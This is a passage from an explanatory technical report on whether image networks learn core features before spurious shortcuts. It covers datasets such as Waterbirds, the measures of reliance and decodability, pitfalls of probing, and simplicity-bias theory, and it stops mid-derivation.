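# Do neural networks learn human-meaningful features before spurious shortcuts?

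## What are meaningful features, spurious features and shortcuts?

A neural network that classifies images learns from labelled examples, and most examples contain more than one clue to their label. Some clues define the label, while others only tend to appear with it. The Waterbirds dataset has both kinds. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of one set of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds such as the albatross and waterfowl such as the mallard) from landbirds (all other species). The bird alone determines the label, but 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds in front of forest, so the background also predicts the label well.

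The training set has 4,795 pictures, and LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list how they fall into four groups:

| Bird | Background | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 1.2% |

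A rule that ignored the bird and went by the scenery would get 4,555 of these pictures right, or 95%. Only the remaining 240 count against it. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, until it classified every training picture correctly. On new pictures it scored 97.3% on average, with the groups weighted as in the training set. On the group where it did worst, it scored 60.0%. The birds in that group are no stranger than the others, so the likely culprit is the background. (Some of the dataset's labels are wrong, as LaBonte and colleagues note, which blurs the exact figures a little.)

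### How training picks up a feature

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next. Training changes them in small steps. At each step the network classifies a batch of examples, a loss function turns its errors into a single number, and gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers that number. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, write the step in the usual way:

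θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηₜ ∇L(θₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

Here θ is all the weights, B is the batch, L is the loss and η is the step size. The gradient ∇L gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight.

This formula has no term for birds or scenery. If a stronger response to blue water lowers the loss on a batch, the update changes the weights to strengthen that response. Sagawa and colleagues used batches of 128 pictures, and in a Waterbirds batch of that size, the scenery suggests the wrong label in about six. Those six push the weights away from relying on scenery, while the other pictures, more than 120 of them, push the weights toward it.

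Each layer of the network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. The final layer computes the scores for "waterbird" and "landbird" as weighted sums of the previous layer's activations. The activations can therefore encode a feature of the input, such as water in the background, that has little effect on the scores, if the final layer gives those activations small weights. The network's reliance on a feature is how much its output depends on that feature, and it can rise or fall while the feature's encoding stays the same.

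### Core features, spurious features and the groups they make

Researchers have not fully settled what counts as a feature. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) says that so much of this research uses partly artificial data, where the experimenter puts the features in by hand, because there is no general and rigorous definition.

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) defines core and spurious features for inputs that are strings of +1s and −1s. The core feature is a function of some of the positions, and its value is the label. The spurious feature is a function of other positions and is not used to set the label. The remaining positions are noise. With probability λ, the experimenters draw an example on which the two functions agree; otherwise, they draw one on which the functions disagree. The examples on which they agree form the majority group, and the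 rest form the minority group.

The number λ is the correlation strength. When λ is 0.5, the spurious feature carries no information about the label, at least when each feature takes its two values equally often. When λ is 1, the minority group is empty, so nothing in the training data distinguishes the core feature from the spurious one. In Waterbirds, λ is 0.95. The majority groups are landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and the minority is the 240 images of landbirds on water or waterbirds on land.

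Colored-MNIST, another dataset that recurs in this research, consists of handwritten digits coloured so that colour correlates with the label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) labels each digit by whether it is below five, then flips a quarter of the labels at random. The colour matches the resulting label on 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. In training, colour therefore predicts the label better than shape, which can be right at most 75% of the time. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data, far below random guessing.

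CelebA's training set has 162,770 celebrity portraits. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. The set includes 22,880 blond women but only 1,387 blond men, while people who are not blond are about equally split between women and men. Gender therefore matches hair colour (blond women and men who are not blond) in just 55% of the portraits, and λ is not very informative for a dataset this lopsided. The effect on a network is still large. Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

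A domino image consists of two pictures, one stacked above the other, each with a feature that predicts the label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) stacked a handwritten 0 on a car for one class and a handwritten 1 on a truck for the other. Both halves predict the label perfectly in their data, so the experimenter chooses which half to call core, and the network cannot learn that choice from the data.

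### Meaningful to people, or tied to the label?

A feature can be both human-meaningful and spurious, although the report's question implies that it must be one or the other. For example, people can easily recognise and name the lake behind a duck, but the lake doesn't determine whether "duck" is the correct label.

Researchers use "spurious" to mean several different things. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers to find out why researchers objected to the correlations they called spurious. The most common objection, found in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails on new data. Others were that it is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it might do harm (80) and that a person would not use it (53). A paper could contain more than one objection. Only 12 papers relied on the definition from statistics, under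 which a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other. A correlation that is spurious in this sense can still hold on new data. For example, the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so one will continue to predict the other although neither causes it.

Features differ in whether people can name them and whether they determine the label, which gives four combinations. People can name both the shape of the bird and the water, but only the shape determines the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes pixel patterns that are harder to place. They are almost invisible to people and nobody can name them, but they can predict the label on new images too. Whether they should be called core is debatable, because the people who wrote the labels never noticed them.

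An example of the fourth combination would be a hospital scanner that leaves a faint grain in every X-ray. If that hospital treats many pneumonia patients, the grain predicts pneumonia there but not elsewhere. The best-known real case is similar. Zech and colleagues, whose 2018 study Bell and Wang retell, found that a pneumonia detector had picked up on a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the X-ray and that differs between hospitals. The token shows nothing about the lungs, but a network can use it to identify the hospital, and some hospitals have more pneumonia than others. Because a radiologist can see the token and say what it is, this case belongs with the lake behind the duck rather than in the fourth combination. All four of Bell and Wang's complaints apply to it, so it is a memorable warning but doesn't help readers tell the complaints apart.

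In Waterbirds, Colored-MNIST, CelebA and the Domino images, people can name both of the competing features. Results from these datasets therefore provide evidence about whether networks learn core features before spurious ones, but very little about whether they learn nameable features before unnameable ones.

### A circular definition, and how to avoid it

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. This definition does not depend on when during training a network learns the rule. In their toy example, a network has to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. New images with the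 same layout cannot show which rule a network has learned. When the experimenters moved the shapes to other positions, a small network that had done very well did no better than chance, which showed that it had relied on position.

Qiu and colleagues remark that the literature often treats "spurious", "shortcut" and "easier" as interchangeable. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) makes ease part of the definition: the shortcut is the feature with more availability (how easily a network can extract it) and less predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label). If "easier" also means "learned sooner", then shortcuts are learned first by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

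In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) come close to circular reasoning. They trained networks to read digits whose colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, accuracy was 50.3%, against 96.4% for a network trained without the colour link. When the network had to name the colour instead, with the digit as the linked feature, accuracy was 99.97%. They call the colour bias malignant and the digit bias benign, and they interpret the difference as colour being "easier" to learn. They also show that under a malignant bias the loss falls first on the images that fit the bias, and they again explain this by the bias being easier to learn. The two measurements are separate, and it is useful to know that they go together, but they never measure ease apart from the effects it is supposed to explain.

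One solution is to measure difficulty by something other than time. Shah and colleagues count the straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using one feature alone. A feature that needs one piece is simpler than one that needs four, regardless of what a network later does with it. Gradient training's tendency to fit simple functions first is called simplicity bias. Hermann and colleagues set availability by hand, for instance by multiplying one feature's signal in the input. This is essential because they also describe availability as whatever makes a network use a feature more than the statistics alone would warrant, and under that description networks would favour available features by definition.

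Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, call a spurious feature harmful if breaking its link with the label would make the task more difficult for the network, so the definition depends on how difficulty is measured. One measure they review is the number of training steps before a network gets an example right for good, which would make "harmful" mean "learned early". They chose prediction depth instead, which is the number of layers an image must pass through before a simple classifier working on the activations reaches its final answer. Using this measure, they built Domino images in which the spurious half was the more difficult one. A network trained on clothing pictures with a spurious photograph of a plane or car above them scored 98.95% when the photograph was blanked out. A network trained with an easily read digit instead of the photograph scored 50.75%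 when the digit was blanked out, although the spurious half had matched the label perfectly during training in both cases. A spurious feature can therefore be more difficult than the meaningful one, and a network may then hardly use it.

Qiu and colleagues define a feature's complexity by how long gradient training takes to learn it. They avoid circularity by using the time a network needs to learn a feature on its own to predict the time it needs when a second feature competes. This prediction can fail, so it doesn't follow from the definition alone.

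A shortcut can therefore be defined as a spurious feature that a network relies on in place of the core feature, regardless of when the network began relying on it. If a network classified images by the bird for its first thousand training steps and by the water from then on, the water would still be a shortcut.

Which feature a network learns first depends on how hard each is to extract and how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. The network usually learns the spurious feature first when it is much easier to extract than the core feature and agrees with the label in nearly all examples. Qiu and colleagues found that most of the common benchmarks are like this. When the two features are closer in difficulty, the network may learn them at the same time, and when the core feature is easier, the network can learn it first.

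## How is the order of learning measured?

A network can learn a feature in the sense that its activations encode it, or in the sense that its output depends on it. The two senses differ because activations can encode a feature that hardly affects the output. Researchers have a measure for each sense. They compute it at a series of checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) and record when the value passes a threshold. The order in which the network learns features can differ between the two measures.

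### Reliance

Qiu and colleagues measure reliance as a correlation on group-balanced data, where the spurious feature agrees with the label on exactly half of the examples. Let f(x) be the value of a feature on input x, either +1 or −1, and let h(x) be the network's score, whose sign is its prediction. Then

reliance on f = E[ f(x) · sgn h(x) ]

where E is the average over the balanced data. An example adds +1 when the prediction matches the feature and −1 when it does not, so the result is the share of matches minus the share of mismatches. If f is the core feature, this is the core correlation, and if f is the spurious feature, it is the spurious correlation.

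For labels of +1 and −1, the core correlation is twice the mean accuracy over the groups, minus one. Qiu and colleagues mistakenly write that the two are equal. A mean accuracy of 95% gives a core correlation of 0.90, and a core correlation of 0.95 needs a mean accuracy of 97.5%. The two rise and fall together, but the same threshold is stricter when applied to the correlation.

Suppose a network correctly classifies 95% of the majority examples and 15% of the minority examples. A correct answer on a majority example matches both features, and a wrong answer on a minority example matches the spurious one.

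| Examples | Share of balanced data | Predictions matching the core feature | Predictions matching the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Minority | 50% | 15% | 85% |
| All | 100% | 55% | 90% |

The core correlation is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 and the spurious correlation is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. In general, with majority accuracy a and minority accuracy b, the core correlation is a + b − 1 and the spurious correlation is a − b. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) note that a predictor using only the spurious feature has majority accuracy 1 and minority accuracy 0. Its core correlation is therefore 0 and its spurious correlation is 1.

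The two correlations add up to 2a − 1, which cannot exceed 1. When the core correlation is 0.95 or higher, the spurious correlation is therefore at most 0.05, even if the activations still encode the spurious feature well. With any threshold above 0.5, reliance can never classify both features as learned at the same checkpoint, so testing whether a network learns them together requires another measure.

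Some experimenters test how much a network relies on a feature by removing the feature instead of balancing it, as Murali and colleagues did with their Domino images. The results can vary widely between runs. When they marked one class with a small white patch in the spurious half, accuracy after blanking averaged 68.8% over four runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Someone who ran the test only once could have concluded that the network relied heavily on the patch or very little.

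### Decodability

To measure decodability, Qiu and colleagues freeze the network and refit only its last layer, using the feature of interest as the target. Let z(x) be the activations that enter the last layer, and let w and b be the weights and offset that logistic regression finds when it predicts f from z. Then

decodability of f = E[ f(x) · sgn( w · z(x) + b ) ]

At the end of each epoch (a fixed quantity of training examples), the researchers fit the regression to the network's activations on up to 2,000 examples from a balanced validation set, then score it on up to 2,000 others. They do this separately for the core feature and the spurious one. The refitted layer is a linear probe. Both decodability values can reach 1, because an increase in one doesn't force the other down.

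Suppose we add a probe to the example above, and it reads the core feature correctly on 90% of the balanced data. The decoded core correlation is then 0.80, while the core correlation of the network's own output is still 0.10. With a threshold of 0.75, the network has learned the core feature by decodability but not by reliance. Both results are correct because the activations encode the core feature but the final layer makes little use of it. A low probe score would be harder to interpret because, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, the probe may be too weak to extract a feature that the activations do encode.

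For data with more than two classes, Qiu and colleagues use the share of matches minus the share of mismatches. Random guessing scores zero on this measure with two equally common classes but 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 with ten, so a threshold taken from two-class data does not apply to data with more classes.

In a small enough network, a researcher can track feature learning directly in the weights, without a probe or a test set. LaBonte and Muthukumar train networks with one hidden layer on strings of +1s and −1s, where they know which positions carry which feature. They split each hidden unit's weights into a part along the core feature, a part along the spurious feature, and remainders, and plot the length of each part during training. This is harder to do in an image network, because nobody knows in advance which weights respond to a feature such as water.

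### Learning time

A feature's learning time is the first training step at which the chosen measure reaches a threshold τ:

T(f, τ) = min { t : m(f, t) ≥ τ }

Here m(f, t) is the reliance or the decodability of f at step t. Qiu and colleagues use the core correlation with τ = 0.95 and measure time in epochs. They repeat most of their Boolean experiments 30 times. The number of weight updates in an epoch varies across datasets, so epoch counts are hard to compare. By the settings they list, one epoch is about 156 updates on the Boolean data (10,000 examples in batches of 64) but only about 16 on Waterbirds (500 examples in batches of 32).

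Learning time can also be measured for individual examples. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) defines an example's "iteration learned" as the earliest training step from which the network's prediction for that example always matches its final prediction. If the network first predicts "bird" at step 200, switches to "airplane" at step 300 and returns to "bird" for good at step 900, the iteration learned is 900. A first-passage rule, which uses the first step at which the network predicts "bird", would give 200. The definition uses the network's final prediction rather than the true label, so an example that the network ends up getting wrong still has a learning time.

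### Prediction depth as a stand-in for difficulty

Prediction depth, the measure of difficulty that Murali and colleagues chose over learning time, comes from Baldock and colleagues and requires only the finished network. After each layer, they compare an example's activations with those of the training examples and let the 30 nearest ones vote on its class. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every later vote agrees with the network's final prediction:

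PD(x) = min { l : vᵢ(x) = ŷ(x) for every layer i ≥ l }

where vᵢ(x) is the vote after layer i and ŷ(x) is the final prediction. If the final prediction is "bird" and the votes from layer 0 (the raw input) to layer 6 run airplane, airplane, bird, airplane, bird, bird, bird, the depth is 4. The agreement at layer 2 does not count because it did not last.

Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks per dataset and found that examples with a small prediction depth are, on average, learned earlier in training. This held for three architectures and four image datasets. Depths agreed well between networks that started from different random weights. They agreed better between two convolutional networks than between a convolutional network and one without convolutions. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) builds an interactive tool around prediction depth.

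The measure applies to individual examples, so to find the difficulty of a feature, a researcher must average the measure over data in which that feature alone predicts the label. Murali and colleagues did this for the halves of their Domino images. In a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, the mean depth was 2.2 for handwritten digits, 3.9 for clothing and 6.8 for photographs of planes and cars.

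A shallow prediction can be wrong. Baldock and colleagues found that the votes settle early on the wrong class for images of birds flying against a blue background, which the network misclassifies as airplanes. Prediction depth therefore measures how early the layers agree, but not whether they agree because of the core feature.

Depth also depends on how the network was trained, so a mean depth reflects both the dataset and the training method. Baldock and colleagues trained a network on pictures of horses and deer, replacing the usual loss with one that stops changing the network once an example is classified correctly. They also used very small steps, each computed on the whole training set. The classes then separated only in the last layers. Accuracy also fell, from 87.6% to 69.5%, so the comparison does not isolate depth.

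Early in training, the votes on many examples are close to even, and Murali and colleagues mark the depth of those examples as undefined. Hard examples stay undefined the longest, so an average taken at an early checkpoint leaves them out and makes the data look easier than it is.

### What can reverse a measured order

Which feature counts as learned first can depend on the threshold. Suppose reliance on one feature reaches 0.80 at step 100 but 0.95 only at step 5,000, while reliance on a second feature reaches 0.80 at step 1,000 and 0.95 at step 1,500. The first feature is learned earlier under the 0.80 threshold but later under the 0.95 threshold. A feature may also never reach a fixed threshold. On the Domino images of Qiu and colleagues, the core correlation stayed well below 0.9, so by the 0.95 rule the network never learned the core feature.

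Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, avoid unreachable thresholds by using relative ones. They trained the language model RoBERTa from scratch, tested it throughout, and recorded how many updates the model needed to reach 90%, 95% or 97% of its own best score on each test. But a relative threshold can make a task look learned when it isn't. One test asked how often something is true, for instance whether a chicken always, sometimes or never has horns. The model scored best on it before training began and mostly got worse afterwards, so by the relative rule it had learned the task at step zero. A feature whose score levels off at a low value will also look "97% learned" early on. Publishing the whole curve and several thresholds is safer than choosing one kind of threshold.

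Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely researchers can measure the order of learning. If they save the network every 20,000 steps, a feature learned at step 300 and another learned at step 15,000 both first appear at step 20,000. Liu and colleagues saved a copy every 20,000 steps over a run of a million and added extra copies during the first 12,800 steps, for a total of about 62. The early copies matter most, since *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) finds that features in language models appear and vanish fastest in the opening phase. A learning time is an interval from the last checkpoint below the threshold to the first one above it, and if two features' intervals overlap, they don't show which feature was learned first. Random variation between runs widens these intervals, and Qiu and colleagues report that this variation is large on their hardest Boolean tasks.

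The capacity of the probe can matter as much as the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes that label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probes to predict it. Only memorisation can solve this control task. They call the real accuracy minus the control accuracy the probe's selectivity:

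| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The stronger probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task and far more on the random one, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a ranking. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang compared layers, but the ranking of two checkpoints of one network could reverse in the same way.

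Baldock and colleagues had the same problem with prediction depth. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, logistic regression separated all the training images after the network's first convolution (its first layer of image filters). Depths based on logistic regression would have been almost uniformly shallow, which is one reason they used nearest neighbours instead.

Researchers disagree about whether a probe should be weak. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that selectivity penalises memorisation for no good reason, and that a more complex probe lowers the risk of misjudging what a model has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that control-task accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe, since it dropped substantially when the probes moved from a trained model to a random one. In *Information-Theoretic Probing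 with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov propose replacing accuracy with a measure that also counts the effort a probe needs, in probe size or training data. The dispute is unresolved, but a study of learning order can partly avoid it. A linear probe is especially suitable at the input to the network's last layer, because that layer is also linear and could use whatever the probe can read there. If a stronger probe gives a different order, the study should report both.

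Decodability can be high before any training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and fitted linear decoders to the activations of untrained networks. Colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network. On other images, where a large letter was made up of small copies of another letter, decoders identified each letter more than 60% of the time, when chance was 4.3%. A decodability threshold would therefore count colour as learned before training began. Hermann and Lampinen instead compare each trained network with an untrained one, and call a feature "enhanced" if its decodability is higher in the trained network and "suppressed" if it is lower. The decodability of a suppressed feature can still be well above chance.

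The same problem affects other methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It shows that a probe can predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a language model with random weights, and it recommends testing every finding against a randomised network of the same architecture. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a model's activations as a few active components. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that these components can receive good interpretability scores even when the model is random.

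Voita and Titov found that trained models did not clearly beat random ones on four of seven language datasets. The test data may partly explain this. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023) removed test items that a probe could answer from memory, and trained models then significantly outperformed random ones in almost all cases.

The right baseline for a fine-tuned network is the pretrained network it started from. Qiu and colleagues note that pretrained networks often encode the core feature very well before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can only show when the network starts to use that feature.

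A test set that keeps the training correlation can completely hide the difference between the features. At a correlation strength of 0.95, the network in the worked example would score 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 15% = 91%, and its core correlation would appear to be 0.82 instead of 0.10. A network that ignored the core feature would score even higher, at 95%. At a correlation strength of 0.99, such a network would have an apparent core correlation of 0.98 and pass the 0.95 threshold without having learned the core feature. Murali and colleagues found that the clothing network scored 99.95% on validation images that kept the correlation, but dropped to chance without the spurious digit.

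Probes have the same problem. At a correlation strength of 0.95, a probe for the bird that actually uses the background will be right 95% of the time. Both the probe's training data and its test data need to be balanced, because a probe fitted to correlated data may learn the background and then fail on the balanced test, making the core feature look less decodable than it is. Hermann and Lampinen deliberately kept the correlation in one validation set, since many real datasets draw training and validation images from the same source. Such a set is suitable for studying performance on data like the training data, but accuracy on it cannot distinguish between two features that nearly always agree.

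### A minimal protocol

A fair comparison of two features needs at least these steps:

1. Train the network on each feature alone. For the core feature, set the correlation strength to 0.5. For the spurious feature, keep the same inputs and use the spurious feature as the label.
2. Train the network on the correlated data with the same architecture, optimiser and batch size, and repeat every run with several random seeds. The optimiser alone can change the result: in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), Adam gave a higher decoded core correlation than plain gradient descent on Boolean data.
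3. Save the network before the first update, then often at the start and less often later, and count time in updates.
4. At each checkpoint, measure the reliance on both features and the decodability of both, using balanced data to fit the probes and separate balanced data to test them.
5. Compare decodability with its value before the first update, and repeat the measurement with a probe of different capacity.
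6. Report the curves and the learning times at several thresholds, and call the order undecided where the intervals overlap.

A core feature may be learned late because it is slow to learn by itself or because the spurious feature delays it, and the runs on single features are needed to distinguish these explanations. Suppose the spurious feature takes 500 updates alone, the core feature takes 4,000 alone, and the core feature takes 9,000 when the two compete. The core feature is then slower even by itself, and competition adds another 5,000 updates. If the core feature had also taken 9,000 updates alone, the spurious feature would have been learned first without delaying it.

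## What makes one feature faster to learn than another?

A core feature can be slow to learn even when no spurious feature competes with it. The reasons are easiest to see in a network simple enough to solve by hand. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived formulas for the course of training in a deep linear network, which has several layers of weights but no nonlinear units between them. With two layers, W₁ and W₂, the output for an input x is W₂W₁x. A single layer could compute the same functions but would learn them with different timing.

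### An exactly solvable case

The derivation assumes that the input components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. One matrix, the average product of outputs and inputs, then contains all the information the data provide about the task. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pairs, each linking an input direction to an output direction. The input direction is the linear network's version of a feature, and the pair's singular value s measures how strongly the output varies with the input along that direction.

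Let a be the weight from the input direction to the hidden layer, and b the weight from the hidden layer to the output direction. The network's response along the pair is ab, and the correct response is s. Gradient descent on the squared error gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The speed of each weight depends on the size of the other, so two small weights both grow slowly at first. If they start out equal, which is a reasonable approximation for small random weights, the response u = ab follows

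τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is far below s, it grows almost exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, so a direction with twice the singular value grows at twice the rate. Integrating gives the time to go from u₀ to u₁:

t = (τ/2s) · ln[ u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁)) ]

The logarithm changes little with s, so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s.

Take two directions with s = 2 and s = 0.5, both starting from a response of 0.001:

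| | s = 2 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers: time to half the correct response | 1.90τ | 6.21τ |
| Two layers: time to 95% of it | 2.64τ | 9.16τ |
| One layer: time to 95% of it | 3.0τ | 3.0τ |

When the strong direction reaches 95% of its final value, the weak one is at 2.7% of its own. The weak direction takes about 3.5 times as long to reach 95%. This factor is below four because the weak direction starts from the same point but has a smaller final value to reach. In a one-layer network, the error shrinks by the same fraction per unit of time in every direction, so no direction is learned before another.

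The order also depends on the initial response being small. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.001, the weak direction would take only 1.9 times as long as the strong one to get halfway.

How far this carries over to nonlinear networks has to be tested empirically. Saxe and colleagues simulated a network with tanh units (a common nonlinearity) and got similar learning curves, but they warn that the match probably depends on the problem. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, 2025) analyses two-layer networks that start from small weights, where the loss falls in steps separated by plateaus. During each plateau, the inactive units slowly align with useful directions, and the loss drops when one of these units grows. Networks with quadratic units that learn modular addition (adding as on a clock face) pick up Fourier features, which are waves of different frequencies, in decreasing order of their coefficients,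 so the strongest component is again learned first.

### Simple functions and simple statistics first

Learning the strongest direction first is one form of simplicity bias. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, tested for another form, linear functions before nonlinear ones, by asking how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for. Let F be the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's prediction and Y the label. The mutual information I(F; Y) measures how much F reveals about Y, and I(F; Y | L) measures how much F still reveals to someone who already knows L. The part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains is

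μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

They trained convolutional networks to sort handwritten digits into low and high, and on two tasks that each divided CIFAR-10 photographs into two classes. A fourth task used artificial data. At the step where each network first matched the linear classifier's performance, μ was between 74% and 80% of I(F; Y) on the four tasks. A random classifier that revealed as much about the label as the linear one explained between 2% and 52%. The 52% was for the digits, where the linear classifier explained 79%, so the evidence from that task is weaker than the 79% suggests. For one photograph task, they chose from many equally good linear classifiers the one that best reproduced the network's predictions, which makes a high figure easier to get.

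The early network's predictions on real inputs mostly agree with a linear rule, but the network itself need not be linear, because its decision boundary can be very irregular in regions with no data. Later in training, μ levelled off instead of falling, so the network kept what the linear classifier could explain and added to it. Nakkiran and colleagues repeated the experiment with small convolutional networks of two, four and six layers in place of the linear classifier. The phases were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks, perhaps because the number of layers is a poor measure of complexity.

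Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, looked for simplicity in the data instead of the learned function. They began with a perceptron, a single unit that separates two classes with a straight boundary. At first its weights pointed along the difference between the two class means. The weights then turned toward the best classifier that uses only means and covariances, and later toward the best possible classifier, which also uses higher-order statistics (those that involve more than two input values at a time).

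To test deeper networks, the researchers made three imitations of CIFAR-10. The crudest drew each class from a Gaussian distribution with the correct mean and covariance, which produced images that looked like coloured fog. The other two came from image generators and were more realistic. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each version and tested it on real CIFAR-10 photographs throughout training. The network trained on Gaussian images matched the one trained on real photographs for about the first 50 steps. For the two generators, the match lasted about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. This means that a network trained on real photographs gains nothing measurable from structure beyond means and covariances during its first 50 or so steps. A network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, went through the same sequence faster, so small random starting weights cannot be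 the whole explanation. All of the deep-network tests used CIFAR-10.

These are different kinds of simplicity. The perceptron's boundary is a straight line throughout training, so its complexity never changes by Shah and colleagues' count of straight pieces, although the statistics it uses do. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reviews the literature and lists several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent, including the finding that networks often fit low-frequency components of a function before high-frequency ones. "The simpler feature comes first" is therefore a definite prediction only once the experimenter has chosen a measure of simplicity.

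The amount of data matters as well as the length of training. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest total description of the data, which consists of a rule plus a list correcting its errors. Suppose a rule based on scenery is right on 95% of examples, and a perfect rule based on the bird takes 1,000 more bits to write down. Correcting the scenery rule takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the bird rule gives the shorter total after about 3,500 examples. On partly artificial data, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features as the dataset grew, in the way this kind of calculation predicts. Because this result is about dataset size, it shows which feature a trained network ends up using, and only indirectly which it learned first.

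### Predictivity and availability

In natural images, a feature that is easy to extract may also predict the label reliably, so it is hard to tell which property matters. Hermann and colleagues varied the two separately. Each of their examples has a shortcut value and a core value, drawn from bell curves whose centres depend on the class. The distance μ of the centres from zero determines how predictive the feature is. To form the input, they multiplied each value by an amplification α, placed it along its own random direction in 100 dimensions, and added the two resulting vectors. A larger α makes a feature more available, meaning easier to extract, without making it more predictive.

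The core feature always had a predictivity of 0.9, and the shortcut's was never higher. Because the two features are correlated, even a statistically optimal classifier relies partly on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut, relative to the core feature, minus the optimal classifier's.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers and was larger with nonlinear units than with linear ones. Networks also relied less on a feature if the experimenters had scrambled it through several random nonlinear layers, which a network would have to undo. In a version with images, the features were the colours of a circle and a square, and making the circle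 larger was enough to bias a ResNet-18 toward its colour.

All these measurements come from trained networks, so they show how availability affects final reliance on a feature, but not how quickly the feature is learned. A short calculation links availability to early learning. The first classifier that the perceptron of Refinetti and colleagues learned was the difference between class means. In these data, that difference is 2αμ along each feature's direction, so such a classifier gives each direction a weight proportional to αμ. The input along that direction already contains a factor of α, so the feature's influence on the score is proportional to α²μ, and availability counts for more than predictivity at this first stage. For predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85, μ is 1.28 and 1.04. With equal amplification, the core feature has 1.2 times the influence of the shortcut, but if the shortcut has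 twice the amplification, it has 3.2 times the influence of the core feature.

A linear network can correct this later by shrinking the weight on the amplified direction, and Hermann and colleagues found that trained linear networks had relatively little bias. To explain why nonlinear networks keep more of it, they analysed very wide two-layer networks, for which training is approximately a regression that uses a fixed measure of similarity between inputs (the neural tangent kernel). They rescaled each feature slightly and calculated how much the prediction changed. In the linear network both features have the same effect. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, the effects differ, and the sign of the difference is the sign of

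α₁²μ₁² − α₂²μ₂²

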